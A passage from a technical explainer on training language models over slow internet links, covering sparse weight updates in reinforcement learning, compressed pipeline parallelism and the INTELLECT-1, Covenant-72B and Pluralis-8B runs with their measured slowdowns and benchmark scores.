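| FP8, an 8-bit format | 0.07% |

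The changes are scattered across the whole model. Only 5 to 6% of the weight matrices and other parameter groups had no changes in a given step, so skipping unchanged matrices would save little. Even in the mixture-of-experts layers, 98% of the expert matrices changed in every one of ten consecutive steps.

Pre-training doesn't have this advantage because its learning rates are far higher. At a common rate of 0.0003, a single update could move the weight in the example by more than two BF16 steps.

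### PULSE

Miahi and Belilovsky's method, PULSE, sends the generators only the weights that have changed:

1. The trainer compares the new BF16 weights with the previous version.
2. It lists the positions of the changed weights and their new values, and compresses the list.
3. Each generator overwrites its weights at those positions.

PULSE sends new weight values rather than differences, because repeatedly adding differences could introduce rounding errors. Each generator ends up with the same bits as if it had received the full model. Unlike top-k compression in pre-training, PULSE needs no error feedback on the generators' side.

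The positions take up much of the message, as they do in other sparse updates. In Hu and colleagues' size formula, a full copy takes 2 bytes per weight, while a changed weight takes 2 bytes for its value and 4 for its position. If 0.62% of the weights change, the message is 2 ÷ (0.0062 × 6) = 54 times smaller than the full copy. Storing the gaps between positions takes 2 bytes per changed weight instead of 4, and compression can reduce the values to about 1.2 bytes each. With both changes, the message is about 100 times smaller than the full copy.

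Miahi and Belilovsky measured sparsity in five models from three families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each on competition maths problems for 400 steps with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. On average, about 99% of the BF16 weights stayed the same at each step, and the share never fell below 98%.

They also used PULSE in live training over the public internet, with two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained on maths and the other on programming. Each model was trained three times. Updates averaged 108 MB, about 130 times smaller than the full 14 GB model. At 60 Mbit/s, an update of that size takes 14 seconds to arrive, while a full copy takes 31 minutes. Checksums confirmed that every transfer reproduced the weights exactly.

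For a 7-billion-parameter model, Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that PULSE reduces the bandwidth needed for 90% utilisation from 20 to 0.2 Gbit/s. They assume 50 seconds of computing between transfers, which leaves about 5.6 seconds for each transfer, enough to send 14 GB at 20 Gbit/s or 140 MB at 0.2 Gbit/s. With longer computing intervals, both bandwidth requirements would fall in proportion.

The savings also persist when there are delays. When Miahi and Belilovsky used each set of rollouts for up to 32 updates before generating new ones, at least 98.5% of the weights stayed the same at each update. More than 98% of the weights were identical even between versions eight updates apart, so a generator that misses several versions can catch up by receiving a fairly small message. The experiment measured only sparsity, so it provides little evidence about how well a model learns from rollouts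 that old.

Other groups have seen similar sparsity in larger models. Hu and colleagues found that at least 98% of weights stayed the same in models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that the share of weights changing quickly fell below 1% and stayed there for 800 steps. Jiang and colleagues found that 0.6 to 1.2% of weights changed in the first five steps for six models, but about 2% changed in later steps for two of the Qwen3 models. A hundredfold saving is therefore realistic but not guaranteed.

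### Small subnetworks or just rounding?

Before PULSE, researchers had noticed that reinforcement learning leaves many weights unchanged over a whole run. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Across ten models and seven algorithms, about 5 to 30% of the weights had changed. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers, at least 85% changed.

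Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs while updating only the parameters that had changed the first time. These models did slightly better than the originals. One solved 72.2% of a set of maths problems, compared with 69.8% for the model trained in full. Over 90% of the weights ended up practically the same as in the original runs. Developers could not use this method directly to reduce traffic, since they would first have to complete a full run to learn which parameters to train.

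These figures are higher than the 1% in PULSE because they cover whole runs, in which different weights change at different steps. The total grows slowly because many weights change repeatedly. In Hu and colleagues' measurements, about three-quarters of the weights that changed in the tenth step had changed in an earlier one.

Later work disputes that reinforcement learning trains only a small subnetwork. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training with 32-bit numbers. The models performed equally well, but the sparsity disappeared. This is strong evidence that most of the "unchanged" weights had received updates too small for BF16 to store.

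In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also criticise Mukherjee and colleagues for counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. BF16 values below about 0.002 are closer together than that, so a small weight could change without being counted. With a test suited to BF16, Zhu and colleagues found that 8 to 64% of the weights changed over a whole run of reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning still changed more, at least 81%.

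Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding makes the updates look sparse, and most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. But they argue that rounding can't explain where the changes occur. They compared five models trained from the same starting model with different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 58%, compared with about 43% expected by chance. The changes also formed stripes along certain rows and columns. They conclude that the structure of the pre-trained model biases the updates towards certain weights.

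The stripes support this view more strongly than the overlap does. All five runs started from the same weights, and small weights change their BF16 value more easily than large ones, so rounding alone would produce some overlap. The dispute hardly matters for sending weights to generators, which use BF16 and so need only the changes that BF16 can store.

### Learning from slightly old answers

If the generators waited for each update and the trainers waited for each batch of answers, both would often be idle. Asynchronous training avoids this by letting the generators keep generating answers with the old weights until the new ones arrive.

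For INTELLECT-2, sending the weights to all the generators took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mbit/s. In a run with short answers, the trainers had enough checked answers about 22 minutes after a transfer finished, and training on them took another 22 minutes. These stages would take 58 minutes one after another. Jaghouar and colleagues ran them at the same time, so the trainers were rarely idle and worked on answers generated with weights at least two rounds old.

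Answers generated with old weights do less harm than the stale gradients described earlier. A correct solution to a maths problem remains correct after the weights change, and the trainers compute its gradient with their current weights. The main problem is that old answers don't show exactly how the current model would behave, so training may correct mistakes the model has stopped making or miss new ones.

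Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues tested delays on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With answers up to four rounds old, its scores rose as fast as in synchronous training. The 32-billion-parameter model, trained with a two-round delay, also improved, from 76.6 to 78.8 on a maths competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming test, although its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. The delay may still have limited its improvement, because larger models were less stable in the team's tests and they didn't train the 32-billion-parameter model synchronously for comparison.

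*DORA* and *GAC* suggested that a delay of a few steps may do little harm, while a longer one can make training collapse. The longest safe delay probably depends on the model and the algorithm, and it is hard to compare between papers because they count steps differently. In INTELLECT-2, each round included eight updates to the weights, so answers two rounds old could be 16 or more updates behind.

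Sending only the changes would shorten such delays. If PULSE reduced INTELLECT-2's 62 GB transfer a hundredfold, it would take about 8 seconds at the same speed instead of 14 minutes. The generators' weights would still lag somewhat behind the trainer's, because long answers take many minutes to generate.

### Sending weights between sites

At least one company has already used this approach for a large commercial model. Sasha Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor trained its programming model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes generators in several clusters in the United States and Europe. The trainers uploaded only the differences from the previous version of the weights to ordinary cloud storage. Each cluster downloaded these and rebuilt the weights without a direct connection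 to the training cluster. Hu and colleagues point out that Cursor hasn't fully disclosed how it encodes the differences.

Sparse updates take time to process as well as to send. The trainers have to find the changes, and the generators have to fit them into their own arrangement of the weights. NVIDIA's NeMo-DCR does much of this work while data is in transit. Jiang and colleagues timed several systems between two cloud regions, using real updates to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Sending the full model took 47 minutes, PULSE took 13 minutes, and NeMo-DCR took 29 seconds. PULSE was only 3.6 times as fast as a full copy, although it sends far less data. NeMo-DCR's developers ran the comparison, so PULSE might do better in a test run by its own developers.

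For a model with about a trillion parameters, NeMo-DCR took 150 to 300 seconds, compared with 87.5 minutes for the full copy. These tests assumed that 3 to 5% of the weights changed, which is more than in real training. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the faster transfer would make a full round of synchronous training 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast for a model like Kimi K2. Asynchronous training would probably gain less, because it already overlaps part of the transfer with other work.

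Lost or repeated messages are more dangerous when developers send only changes. Each message applies only to the version of the weights the trainers compared against, so a generator that misses one will have the wrong weights. NeMo-DCR made messages about 40% smaller by sending mainly a list of which bits to flip in each changed weight, but applying the same list twice would undo the change. If a transfer fails, the trainers therefore send the complete new values, which are safe to write twice. Jiang and colleagues tested this by shutting down a generator mid-transfer every five steps. Average scores were the same as in runs with full copies and no failures.

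Sparse transfers have an advantage only when links are slow enough. In a setup with 32 training GPUs, sending the full model became faster above about 200 Gbit/s, because finding the changes also takes time. Sparse transfers can still help inside a data center if its network is relatively slow. Hu and colleagues sent the weights of a 106-billion-parameter model from 64 GPUs to 64 others. Without InfiniBand's fast transfer mode, each server had about 23 GB/s of bandwidth, and sending only the changes cut the transfer time from 45.6 to 2.3 seconds.

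### The trainers still need fast links

Both INTELLECT-2 and the live PULSE runs kept their trainers on fast connections. The trainers have to combine gradients at every update, and almost all entries in a gradient are non-zero. Trainers also need much more memory than generators. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a 32-billion-parameter model takes 512 GB before counting activations, which requires at least seven H100s. Exchanging full gradients between these chips over home connections would be as slow as it is in pre-training.

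Miahi and Belilovsky's second method, PULSELoCo, reduces the traffic between separate groups of trainers. It is a version of DiLoCo that sends only the entries of each outer gradient that are large enough to change a BF16 weight, and carries the rest over to later rounds through error feedback. BF16 rounding therefore determines the fraction of entries sent, which was 3.6 to 5.2% in tests with four groups.

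Models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters learned maths about as well with PULSELoCo as with DiLoCo, though some learned more slowly at first. For the 7-billion-parameter model, each group sent 1.77 GB per exchange instead of 30.5 GB. By the same calculation as before, reaching 90% utilisation would require 2.6 Gbit/s instead of 44 Gbit/s. That is still 43 times the speed of a 60 Mbit/s upload connection, which would take almost 4 minutes per exchange, with 50 seconds of computing between exchanges.

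In pre-training, developers could reduce the required bandwidth further by synchronising every few hundred steps. In these reinforcement learning experiments, the longest stable interval was four or eight steps. The generators received new weights only when the trainers synchronised, so with longer intervals, they produced answers using weights that were too out of date.

Generators for the largest models need fast links too. The 62 GB of weights in INTELLECT-2 would fit on two RTX 5090s, with almost no room left for the answers in progress. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB in BF16, enough to fill seven of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. GPUs that share a model this way have to exchange activations for every token they generate, so volunteers with consumer cards could help only if many of them could do this over slow connections.

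## Splitting a model across slow links

Sparse updates reduce the traffic between copies of a model, but each learner still has to hold a complete copy. At 16 bytes per parameter, this takes far more memory than a consumer card has:

| Model | Memory for training | 24 GB cards (RTX 4090) | 32 GB cards (RTX 5090) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 1.2 TB | 48 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.5 TB | 270 | 203 |
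| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.7 TB | 448 | 336 |

By the 16-byte rule, an RTX 4090 could train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but activations also need memory, and *Beyond Top-K* (Ramasinghe, 2025) puts the practical limit at around 400 million.

The chips inside a learner also exchange activations, and sparse updates don't reduce this traffic. A learner can delay sending a weight change until a later round, but the next layer can't start processing a token until it has that token's activations. A learner for a frontier-sized model therefore needs to be a cluster with fast links, unless its machines can split the model in a way that requires them to exchange much less data.

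### Wider layers leave more time for sending

Pipelines are the natural starting point because machines send data only at the boundaries between stages. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *SWARM Parallelism* that pipelines, like tensor parallelism, benefit from wider layers because arithmetic grows with the square of the width, while activations grow only linearly. They call this the square-cube law, because multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations but produces only n² numbers to send.

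Suppose each machine holds one layer and computes at 84 trillion FLOP per second, 40% of an RTX 5090's peak. For each token, each machine sends activations forward and gradients back, at 2 bytes per number.

| Layer width | Computing time per token | Data sent per token | Sending ÷ computing time at 500 Mbit/s | Sending ÷ computing time at 60 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.014 ms | 16 KB | 18 | 152 |
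| 12,288 | 0.13 ms | 49 KB | 6 | 51 |

Tripling the width cuts the ratio of sending time to computing time to a third, but sending still takes far longer than computing in all four cases. Putting several layers on each machine also lowers the ratio, because each machine does more arithmetic without sending more data.

Ryabinin and colleagues measured the effect on Nvidia V100s with 500 Mbit/s links. GPUs were busy 32% of the time at a width of 4,096 and 82% at 12,288. These figures are much higher than the table suggests, probably because the V100s computed several times more slowly than the card in the example. Adding a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds reduced the busy time to 15% and 60%.

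The SWARM system is designed for machines that differ in speed and may go offline without warning. Several machines serve each stage, and small programs called trainers send each piece of work to whichever machine has the shortest queue. If a machine fails, the trainers send its work to another one in the same stage. SWARM also moves machines from stages that have too many to stages that have too few.

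In the main test, 400 Nvidia T4 GPUs in a public cloud trained a language model for about four weeks. It learned about as well per step as a model trained conventionally on 128 A100s. The model had only 1 billion parameters, but each stage reused the same weights for 16 layers, so it needed as much arithmetic as a 13-billion-parameter model. This reuse made the test easier, since the T4s reached 92% of the throughput they would have had on a perfect network with shared weights, but only 46% with ordinary layers.

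### Why activations are hard to compress

SWARM halved its traffic by sending 8-bit numbers. At 60 Mbit/s, the machines in the example above would need to send 50 to 150 times less data. The methods that compress gradients this much do not work for activations.

*Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) explains that when copies of a model compress their gradients separately, the errors partly cancel in the average. In a pipeline, however, each stage after the first computes with activations already distorted by compression, then compresses its own results and passes both sets of errors on. Suppose each boundary adds an error of 1% and each stage doubles the errors it receives. After seven boundaries, the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127%, so the error is larger than the signal. Gradients accumulate errors in the same way during the backward pass.

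In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) proved that errors can grow exponentially with depth when the weights and activations are large enough. When they tried to train an eight-layer model with 100-fold compression, top-k selection and a low-rank approximation both failed. Quantisation also failed at 16-fold compression, its limit. An earlier method of Ramasinghe's, which keeps the same tenth of the positions for every token, did train an 800-million-parameter model. However, it only doubled the training speed at 80 Mbit/s, which he considered far too little.

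### Protocol Models

Ramasinghe and colleagues work at Pluralis, a company that develops ways to train models over the internet. Their method, Protocol Models, changes the model so that its activations can be compressed without error.

Each block in a language model adds its output to the activations it receives, so the activations at any boundary are the token's starting values plus everything the earlier blocks have added. Protocol Models restricts the last matrix in each block so that each block can add only combinations of the same few directions, which form a subspace.

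Suppose a model has a width of four and its subspace has a single direction, (1, 1, 1, 1). A token starts as (1, 0, 2, 5). One block adds (3, 3, 3, 3) and the next adds (−1, −1, −1, −1), so the activations become (3, 2, 4, 7).

1. The sender subtracts the token's starting values, which leaves (2, 2, 2, 2).
2. It sends the number 2 and the token's identity.
3. The receiver looks up the starting values in its own table, adds 2 × (1, 1, 1, 1), and gets (3, 2, 4, 7) again.

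Top-k selection limited to one number would have delivered (0, 0, 0, 7). Gradients compress in the same way, because the earlier blocks can change the activations only along the shared directions and so need only that part of the gradient.

With a width of 4,096 and 40 directions, each machine sends about a hundredth as much data. The drawback is that this limits what the blocks can add. Ramasinghe and colleagues argue that this matters little, because these matrices drift towards a few directions in ordinary training too. Their system also adjusts the subspace slightly every 500 steps.

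Eight GPUs joined by 80 Mbit/s links trained a 2-billion-parameter model at 592 tokens per second with compression, compared with 36 without it and 603 over 100 Gbit/s links. Even over the faster links, the eight GPUs together did only about 7 trillion useful FLOP per second, at most a few percent of their peak, which left plenty of time for sending data. In a larger test, 64 Nvidia L4 GPUs in North America, Europe and Asia used compression to train an 8-billion-parameter model over links of 60 to 350 Mbit/s. They were as fast as GPUs in a single region with links of at least 16 Gbit/s, while the same setup without compression was 13 times slower.

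### Training with volunteers' machines

All of these GPUs were in cloud data centers. Pluralis then trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model, Node0, over a volunteer network. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main bottleneck shifted from activations to gradients, which the machines serving the same stage had to combine at every step.

Its successor, Pluralis-8B, removed that wait. Machines in the same stage average 5% of their weights every 20 steps, as in SPARTA, and keep training during the exchange. Their weights differ between exchanges, so each machine must do the backward pass for the same tokens it handled in the forward pass. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, sending the backward pass to any free machine instead made the loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps.

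The run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026 and trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. Contributors supplied 330 machines, mostly with consumer or workstation cards, and about 60 took part at a time. These machines ran only the five middle stages, of four layers each, alongside some of Pluralis's own. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself. The last stage is the heaviest, and its weights and gradients alone would not fit on a 24 GB card.

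For one sequence of 4,096 tokens, the activations at a boundary between parts of the model total 671 megabits when stored as 32-bit numbers. Sending them at 200 Mbit/s takes 3.4 seconds, and compressing them about 100-fold reduces that to 0.03 seconds. The contributed machines typically computed for 276 milliseconds per batch and waited 139 milliseconds for data. Per unit of peak computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training Llama 3.1 8B.

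These connections were better than a typical home's. Each machine needed a download speed of at least 200 Mbit/s and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds, and the median download speed was 703 Mbit/s. Avraham and colleagues estimated that a machine might have to send 113 to 186 Mbit/s at busy moments, two to three times what a 60 Mbit/s upload connection can carry. Above the minimum speed, extra bandwidth made no difference. Delay mattered more. The machines with the longest delays processed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest, partly because half of the machines with the shortest delays had a datacenter card, the L40S.

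### What compression costs in quality

Ramasinghe and colleagues reported no loss of quality from compression. In their test with the most training tokens per parameter, a 640-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens did slightly better with compression than without it. Pluralis-8B's loss stayed close to that of a run in a single cluster, but that run used the same compressed design, so the comparison doesn't show whether compression reduces quality.

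Aboudib, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *ResBM*, compared Pluralis's published code with uncompressed models and found a clear penalty:

| Model | Pipeline stages | Increase in loss, Protocol Models | Increase in loss, ResBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3.5 billion parameters | 8 to 16 | 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| 8 billion parameters, same layout as Pluralis-8B | 7 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

In the smaller models, the penalty for Protocol Models was still growing when training stopped. The paper reporting this comparison proposes its own method, ResBM, which leaves the blocks unrestricted and compresses activations only at the boundaries between stages. A small network compresses the activations before they are sent and another expands them afterwards, while a few dozen of the values bypass both networks. ResBM's penalty stayed roughly constant during training and was smaller with fewer stages.

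Aboudib and colleagues work for a competitor, ran each setup only once, and did not tune the settings for any method. Their runs were also shorter relative to model size than Pluralis's 640-million-parameter test, so the two results are hard to reconcile. But they also found a penalty for their own method, which makes it more likely that the penalty from 100-fold compression is real.

Even a loss gap of 0.19 is large, given that eight DiLoCo learners raised the loss of a 2.4-billion-parameter model by only about 0.03. If the gap lasted to the end of a full training run, closing it would take roughly three to five times as much compute, based on Charles and colleagues' results for DiLoCo. This estimate is rough because the 8-billion-parameter comparison covered only 11 billion tokens. A better optimiser can make up some of the difference. A 2-billion-parameter ResBM model trained with Muon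 caught up with an uncompressed AdamW model after about 17 billion tokens, though an uncompressed Muon model remained ahead.

### Training experts separately

Pipelines are also hard to use with the largest mixture-of-experts models, because a single layer may not fit on a consumer card. The experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V3 need 45 GB for their 16-bit weights and gradients, even if the optimiser's values are kept in the computer's main memory.

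Epoch AI mentions two projects, learning@home and SPES, that place the experts of one model on different machines. But by the earlier formula for expert parallelism, RTX 5090s on home connections with 60 Mbit/s uploads would spend about 2,400 times as long sending tokens to their experts as computing. Compressing the activations 100-fold would still leave sending 24 times slower than computing.

A developer can avoid this traffic by training the experts separately. Several groups start from the same partly trained model, and each trains its copy on a different kind of text, such as program code or medical papers. The groups exchange nothing until the developer combines their feed-forward networks as the experts of one model, averages the remaining parts, and trains a router to choose among the experts.

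This is likely to reduce quality for several reasons. Each expert learns only from its own group's text, so every group has to learn common skills such as grammar separately. The groups' attention layers diverge, and averaging them may undo some of what they learned. The experts also never learn to work together on the same token. Training all the parts together at the end can repair some of the damage, but that requires fast links again.

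In the DiLoCo experiments, the loss generally rose when learners synchronised less often, which suggests that training experts separately, with no synchronisation at all, may produce a worse model. But a combined model keeps the differences between experts instead of averaging them away, so it is uncertain how much worse a large model would be.

Separate training also saves less memory than it might seem to. DeepSeek-V3 has about 17 billion parameters outside its routed experts, and one routed expert from every layer adds about 2.6 billion. A group that trained both would need about 300 GB, the memory of ten RTX 5090s.

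### Comparing the three approaches

The pipeline figures in this table are for a model shaped like Llama 3.1 405B, with one layer per machine. The figures for separate experts are for DeepSeek-V3.

| | Uncompressed pipeline | Pipeline with 100-fold compression | Separate experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must fit on one machine or group | 51 GB | 51 GB, plus a table of starting values | about 300 GB |
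| Data sent per token | 66 KB | 0.7 KB | none until the experts are combined |
| Sending time per token at 60 Mbit/s | 8.7 ms | 0.09 ms | none until the experts are combined |
| Network delay for one token, forward pass | 125 transfers | 125 transfers | none between groups |

An RTX 5090 would need 0.23 milliseconds to compute one token's share of the pipeline model. Sending the activations over a home upload link would take 38 times as long without compression, but compression would cut that to less than half the computing time, so even a home link could keep up. Most of the 51 GB could stay in main memory, as in Pluralis-8B, leaving about 13 GB of weights and gradients on the card. One copy of the model would still occupy 126 machines.

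A group of small machines could also act as a single learner in a larger run. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) uses Pluralis's compression to let participants who can't hold a whole model form a copy together.

Compression does not shorten the delay of each transfer. This matters little during training, because the machines can work on other sequences while they wait, provided the pipeline holds enough of them to limit idle time. But when generating text, a model can't start on the next token until it has finished the previous one. With a delay of 28 milliseconds per transfer, the median in the Pluralis-8B run, the 125 transfers for each token take 3.5 seconds. An answer of 32,000 tokens, the longest in INTELLECT-2, would take at least 31 hours. Many answers could be generated at once, but in reinforcement learning the trainers would have much newer weights by the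 time each one was finished.

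## The total slowdown, and the runs made over the internet

Training over the internet can take longer than training in one data center for five reasons:

- The learners need more computing to reach the same loss, because they synchronise rarely and compress what they send.
- They wait during any part of an exchange that they can't overlap with computing.
- Some chips are slower than others, so faster ones stand idle.
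- Machines leave without warning, and their replacements have to catch up.
- When anyone can join, the organisers have to check the work and discard some of it.

### A formula for the slowdown

The extra computing and the waiting multiply:

total slowdown = c × (t + w) ÷ t

Here c is the computing needed to reach a given loss, relative to what a single cluster needs. The learners compute for a time t between exchanges and then wait for a time w.

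Prime Intellect trained the model INTELLECT-1 across three continents, alternating 38 minutes of computing with up to 7 minutes of synchronising. Waiting therefore made training take up to 45 ÷ 38 = 1.18 times as long. If Epoch AI's computing penalty of 1.5 for eight DiLoCo learners also applied, the total slowdown would be up to 1.5 × 1.18 = 1.8, and a month of training would take up to 53 days.

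This example is only illustrative, because the penalty of 1.5 comes from smaller models with eight learners that synchronised every 30 steps. INTELLECT-1 had up to 14 learners and synchronised every 100 steps. Nobody trained the same model in a single cluster to measure the real penalty.

Reducing one of these sources of slowdown can increase the other. If INTELLECT-1 had synchronised every 200 steps, waiting would have added 9% instead of 18%, but the total slowdown would have fallen only if c rose by less than 8%. Learners that keep computing during the exchange, as in Streaming DiLoCo, largely avoid this trade-off.

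### INTELLECT-1

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the training of a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in October and November 2024. Thirty contributors supplied servers that each had eight H100s. The run began with four servers and grew to 14, each acting as one learner. The links between servers carried 0.5 to 4 Gbit/s, and the learners sent their outer gradients as 8-bit numbers.

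The next table shows how the median exchange time grew with distance. The last two columns apply the formula with two possible computing penalties.

| Location of learners | Median exchange | Time spent computing | Slowdown if c = 1.25 | Slowdown if c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.7 minutes | 95.7% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| United States and Europe | 6.4 minutes | 85.6% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 7.8 minutes | 83.0% | 1.5 | 1.8 |

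Each learner sent almost 20 GB per exchange, so these times correspond to about 1.5 Gbit/s within the United States and 0.3 Gbit/s worldwide. A ring runs at the speed of its slowest link, and link speeds sometimes dropped for no apparent reason. Prime Intellect's software therefore kept measuring the links and rearranged the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible.

Departures and restarts may have taken more time than the exchanges. The run reached step 74,700 about 80% of the way through, which implies about 93,000 steps in total. At 38 minutes per 100 steps, plus 7.8 minutes per exchange, these would take about 30 days, but the run took 42. Some of the extra time came from pausing all the learners for 30 to 60 minutes whenever a new server downloaded the model. When 4 of 12 servers disappeared at once, training became less stable, and the team went back to a saved version of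 the model.

### Covenant-72B

Lidin and colleagues presented Covenant-72B in March 2026. Training it on 1.1 trillion tokens with SparseLoCo took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Anyone with a server of at least eight B200s could join the run, whereas Prime Intellect had approved INTELLECT-1's participants in advance. Each round used updates from 16.9 learners on average and at most 20, and at least 70 participants contributed over the whole run.

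The learners computed for 20 minutes per round and spent an average of 70 seconds on everything else, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. Waiting added only 6% to the computing time, much less than in INTELLECT-1, even though the model was seven times as large and the learners synchronised more often.

However, the reported exchange time of 70 seconds doesn't fit the reported link speeds. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. At those speeds, uploading a 2 GB update takes 2.4 minutes, and downloading the other 19 learners' updates takes another 10 minutes. The learners would then spend 62% of their time computing. The 70 seconds would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make the links eight times as fast. The run may therefore have needed faster links than reported.

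The chips also did less arithmetic than one might expect from the 94.5%. In each round, a learner processed 30 batches of 192 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, or 11.8 million tokens. By the 6PD rule, its eight B200s ran at about 24% of their 16-bit peak during the fixed 20-minute window. INTELLECT-1's H100s reached 43% while computing. Part of the reason may be that a server that finished early would have had to wait for the window to end.

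If c is 1.2, the penalty implied by the earlier SparseLoCo test with 16 learners and a 2-billion-parameter model, the total slowdown would be roughly 1.3 with 70-second exchanges, or 1.9 with exchanges at the stated link speeds. Neither figure includes the low arithmetic rate or the overhead of checking participants.

### Checking strangers' work

An open run needs protection against participants who send useless or harmful updates, especially when it pays them. Covenant-72B rewarded its participants through a blockchain called Bittensor. A system called Gauntlet decided whose updates to use:

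1. A validator quickly checks that each participant is active and has the current version of the model.
2. For some of the participants, it measures the model's loss on a little text before and after applying their update.
3. It repeats this measurement with text that the participant was not assigned. If the update helps more on this text than on the assigned text, the participant gets a negative score, because it may have copied someone else's work.
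4. It combines the results with the participant's past record and selects the highest-scoring updates.

The learners also scale each selected update relative to the median size, so that no single participant can dominate the average.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs used, so 31% of the submitted work went unused. Some of this was deliberate, because the organisers wanted spare participants to replace any who left. The unused work didn't slow the run down, but it meant that participants did about 1.4 times as much computing as was used to train the model.

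Changing participation also disrupted the training schedule. The learning rate was supposed to fall gradually, but because there were fewer participants than planned, Lidin and colleagues had to hold it constant for 13,500 steps to reach the intended number of tokens.

### Quality compared with centrally trained models

The third large pre-training run was Nous Research's Consilience 40B. It ran on Psyche, a network that *Democratizing AI*, also from Nous Research, describes as using DisTrO to reduce traffic and the Solana blockchain to coordinate participants. As in INTELLECT-1, participants needed approval.

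Lidin and colleagues tested all three models and several centrally trained ones in the same way. The compute figures in this table come from the 6PD rule, and the average covers seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Training | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | internet | 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10²³ | 32.7 | 70.3 | 57.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | central | 2 trillion | 0.8 × 10²³ | 41.7 | 76.2 | 61.3 |
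| Consilience 40B | internet | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 63.7 | 49.0 |
| Covenant-72B | internet | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 | 69.6 |
| K2 (65B) | central | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 | 69.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | central | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B did about as well as K2, an open model trained with 15% more compute. This is good evidence that training over the internet can produce a competent model at this scale. It is weaker evidence that the method doesn't make the model worse, because the two models were trained on different text, and Covenant-72B finished with a short phase that included instructions, maths and code, which may have raised some of its scores. After both models were trained further as chatbots, Covenant-72B scored higher than K2 on following instructions (64.7 to 45.5) but lower on school maths problems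 (63.9 to 79.0).

INTELLECT-1 scored below Llama 2 7B, which was trained with 40% more compute. Falcon-7B is a closer comparison because it used about the same amount of compute as INTELLECT-1. In Prime Intellect's own tests, INTELLECT-1 scored higher than Falcon-7B on MMLU (37.5 to 26.2) but lower on HellaSwag (72.3 to 78.2). INTELLECT-1's training text was mostly educational web pages, which probably helped it answer MMLU's exam questions.

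Consilience did badly for its size. Its MMLU score was no better than the 25% expected from guessing, and Llama 2 7B beat it on all seven tests with less than a third of the training compute. The reason is unclear. DeMo's compression may have contributed, but Nous Research also trained the model on program code and text in many languages, and these tests hardly measure ability in either.

### Smaller runs in 2026

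Pluralis-8B, the pipeline run in which volunteers' GPUs each held a few of the model's layers, finished in June 2026. It used 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, about a fifteenth of Covenant-72B's total, but it provides the best data on training with mismatched chips and with volunteers leaving during the run.

Avraham and colleagues recorded 669 machine arrivals and 607 departures. A new machine first received averaged weights for 400 steps without training. For another 100 steps, it processed text that did not count towards the batch. Each step took about 50 seconds, so a new machine took 7 hours to become fully useful. If every arrival had completed this process, it would have taken up about 9% of the contributed machine time. When many machines left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps.

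A pipeline runs at the speed of its slowest stage, so Pluralis gave the volunteers' stages more machines than they needed. Volunteers leaving then rarely slowed the run, but these stages ran at only 19 to 22% of their peak arithmetic rate, compared with 36 to 39% for Pluralis's own first and last stages. In separate tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, training tolerated a tenfold difference in speed between machines but got worse when fewer than about 85% of them took part in averaging.

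Pluralis relied more on checking participants when they joined than on scoring their updates. A central service tested each machine's hardware and connection, confirmed that it was running unmodified software, and gave it a digital pass that expired unless renewed. This takes less computing than Gauntlet's tests, but the organiser has to control who joins.

CrowdGPT, a community project, is at the small end of these runs. Its *Crowd-v1* model has 658 million parameters according to its listed dimensions, although the same page also gives 502 million. CrowdGPT released the model with random weights for volunteers to train together, so it has no benchmark results. At 16 bytes per parameter, training takes 10.5 GB of memory before activations, which fits on many gaming cards. One RTX 5090 running at 40% of its peak could train the model on 13 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, in about a week.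 A successful run would therefore test CrowdGPT's software and its ability to attract volunteers, but would provide little evidence about training large models.

### From twenty learners to ten thousand

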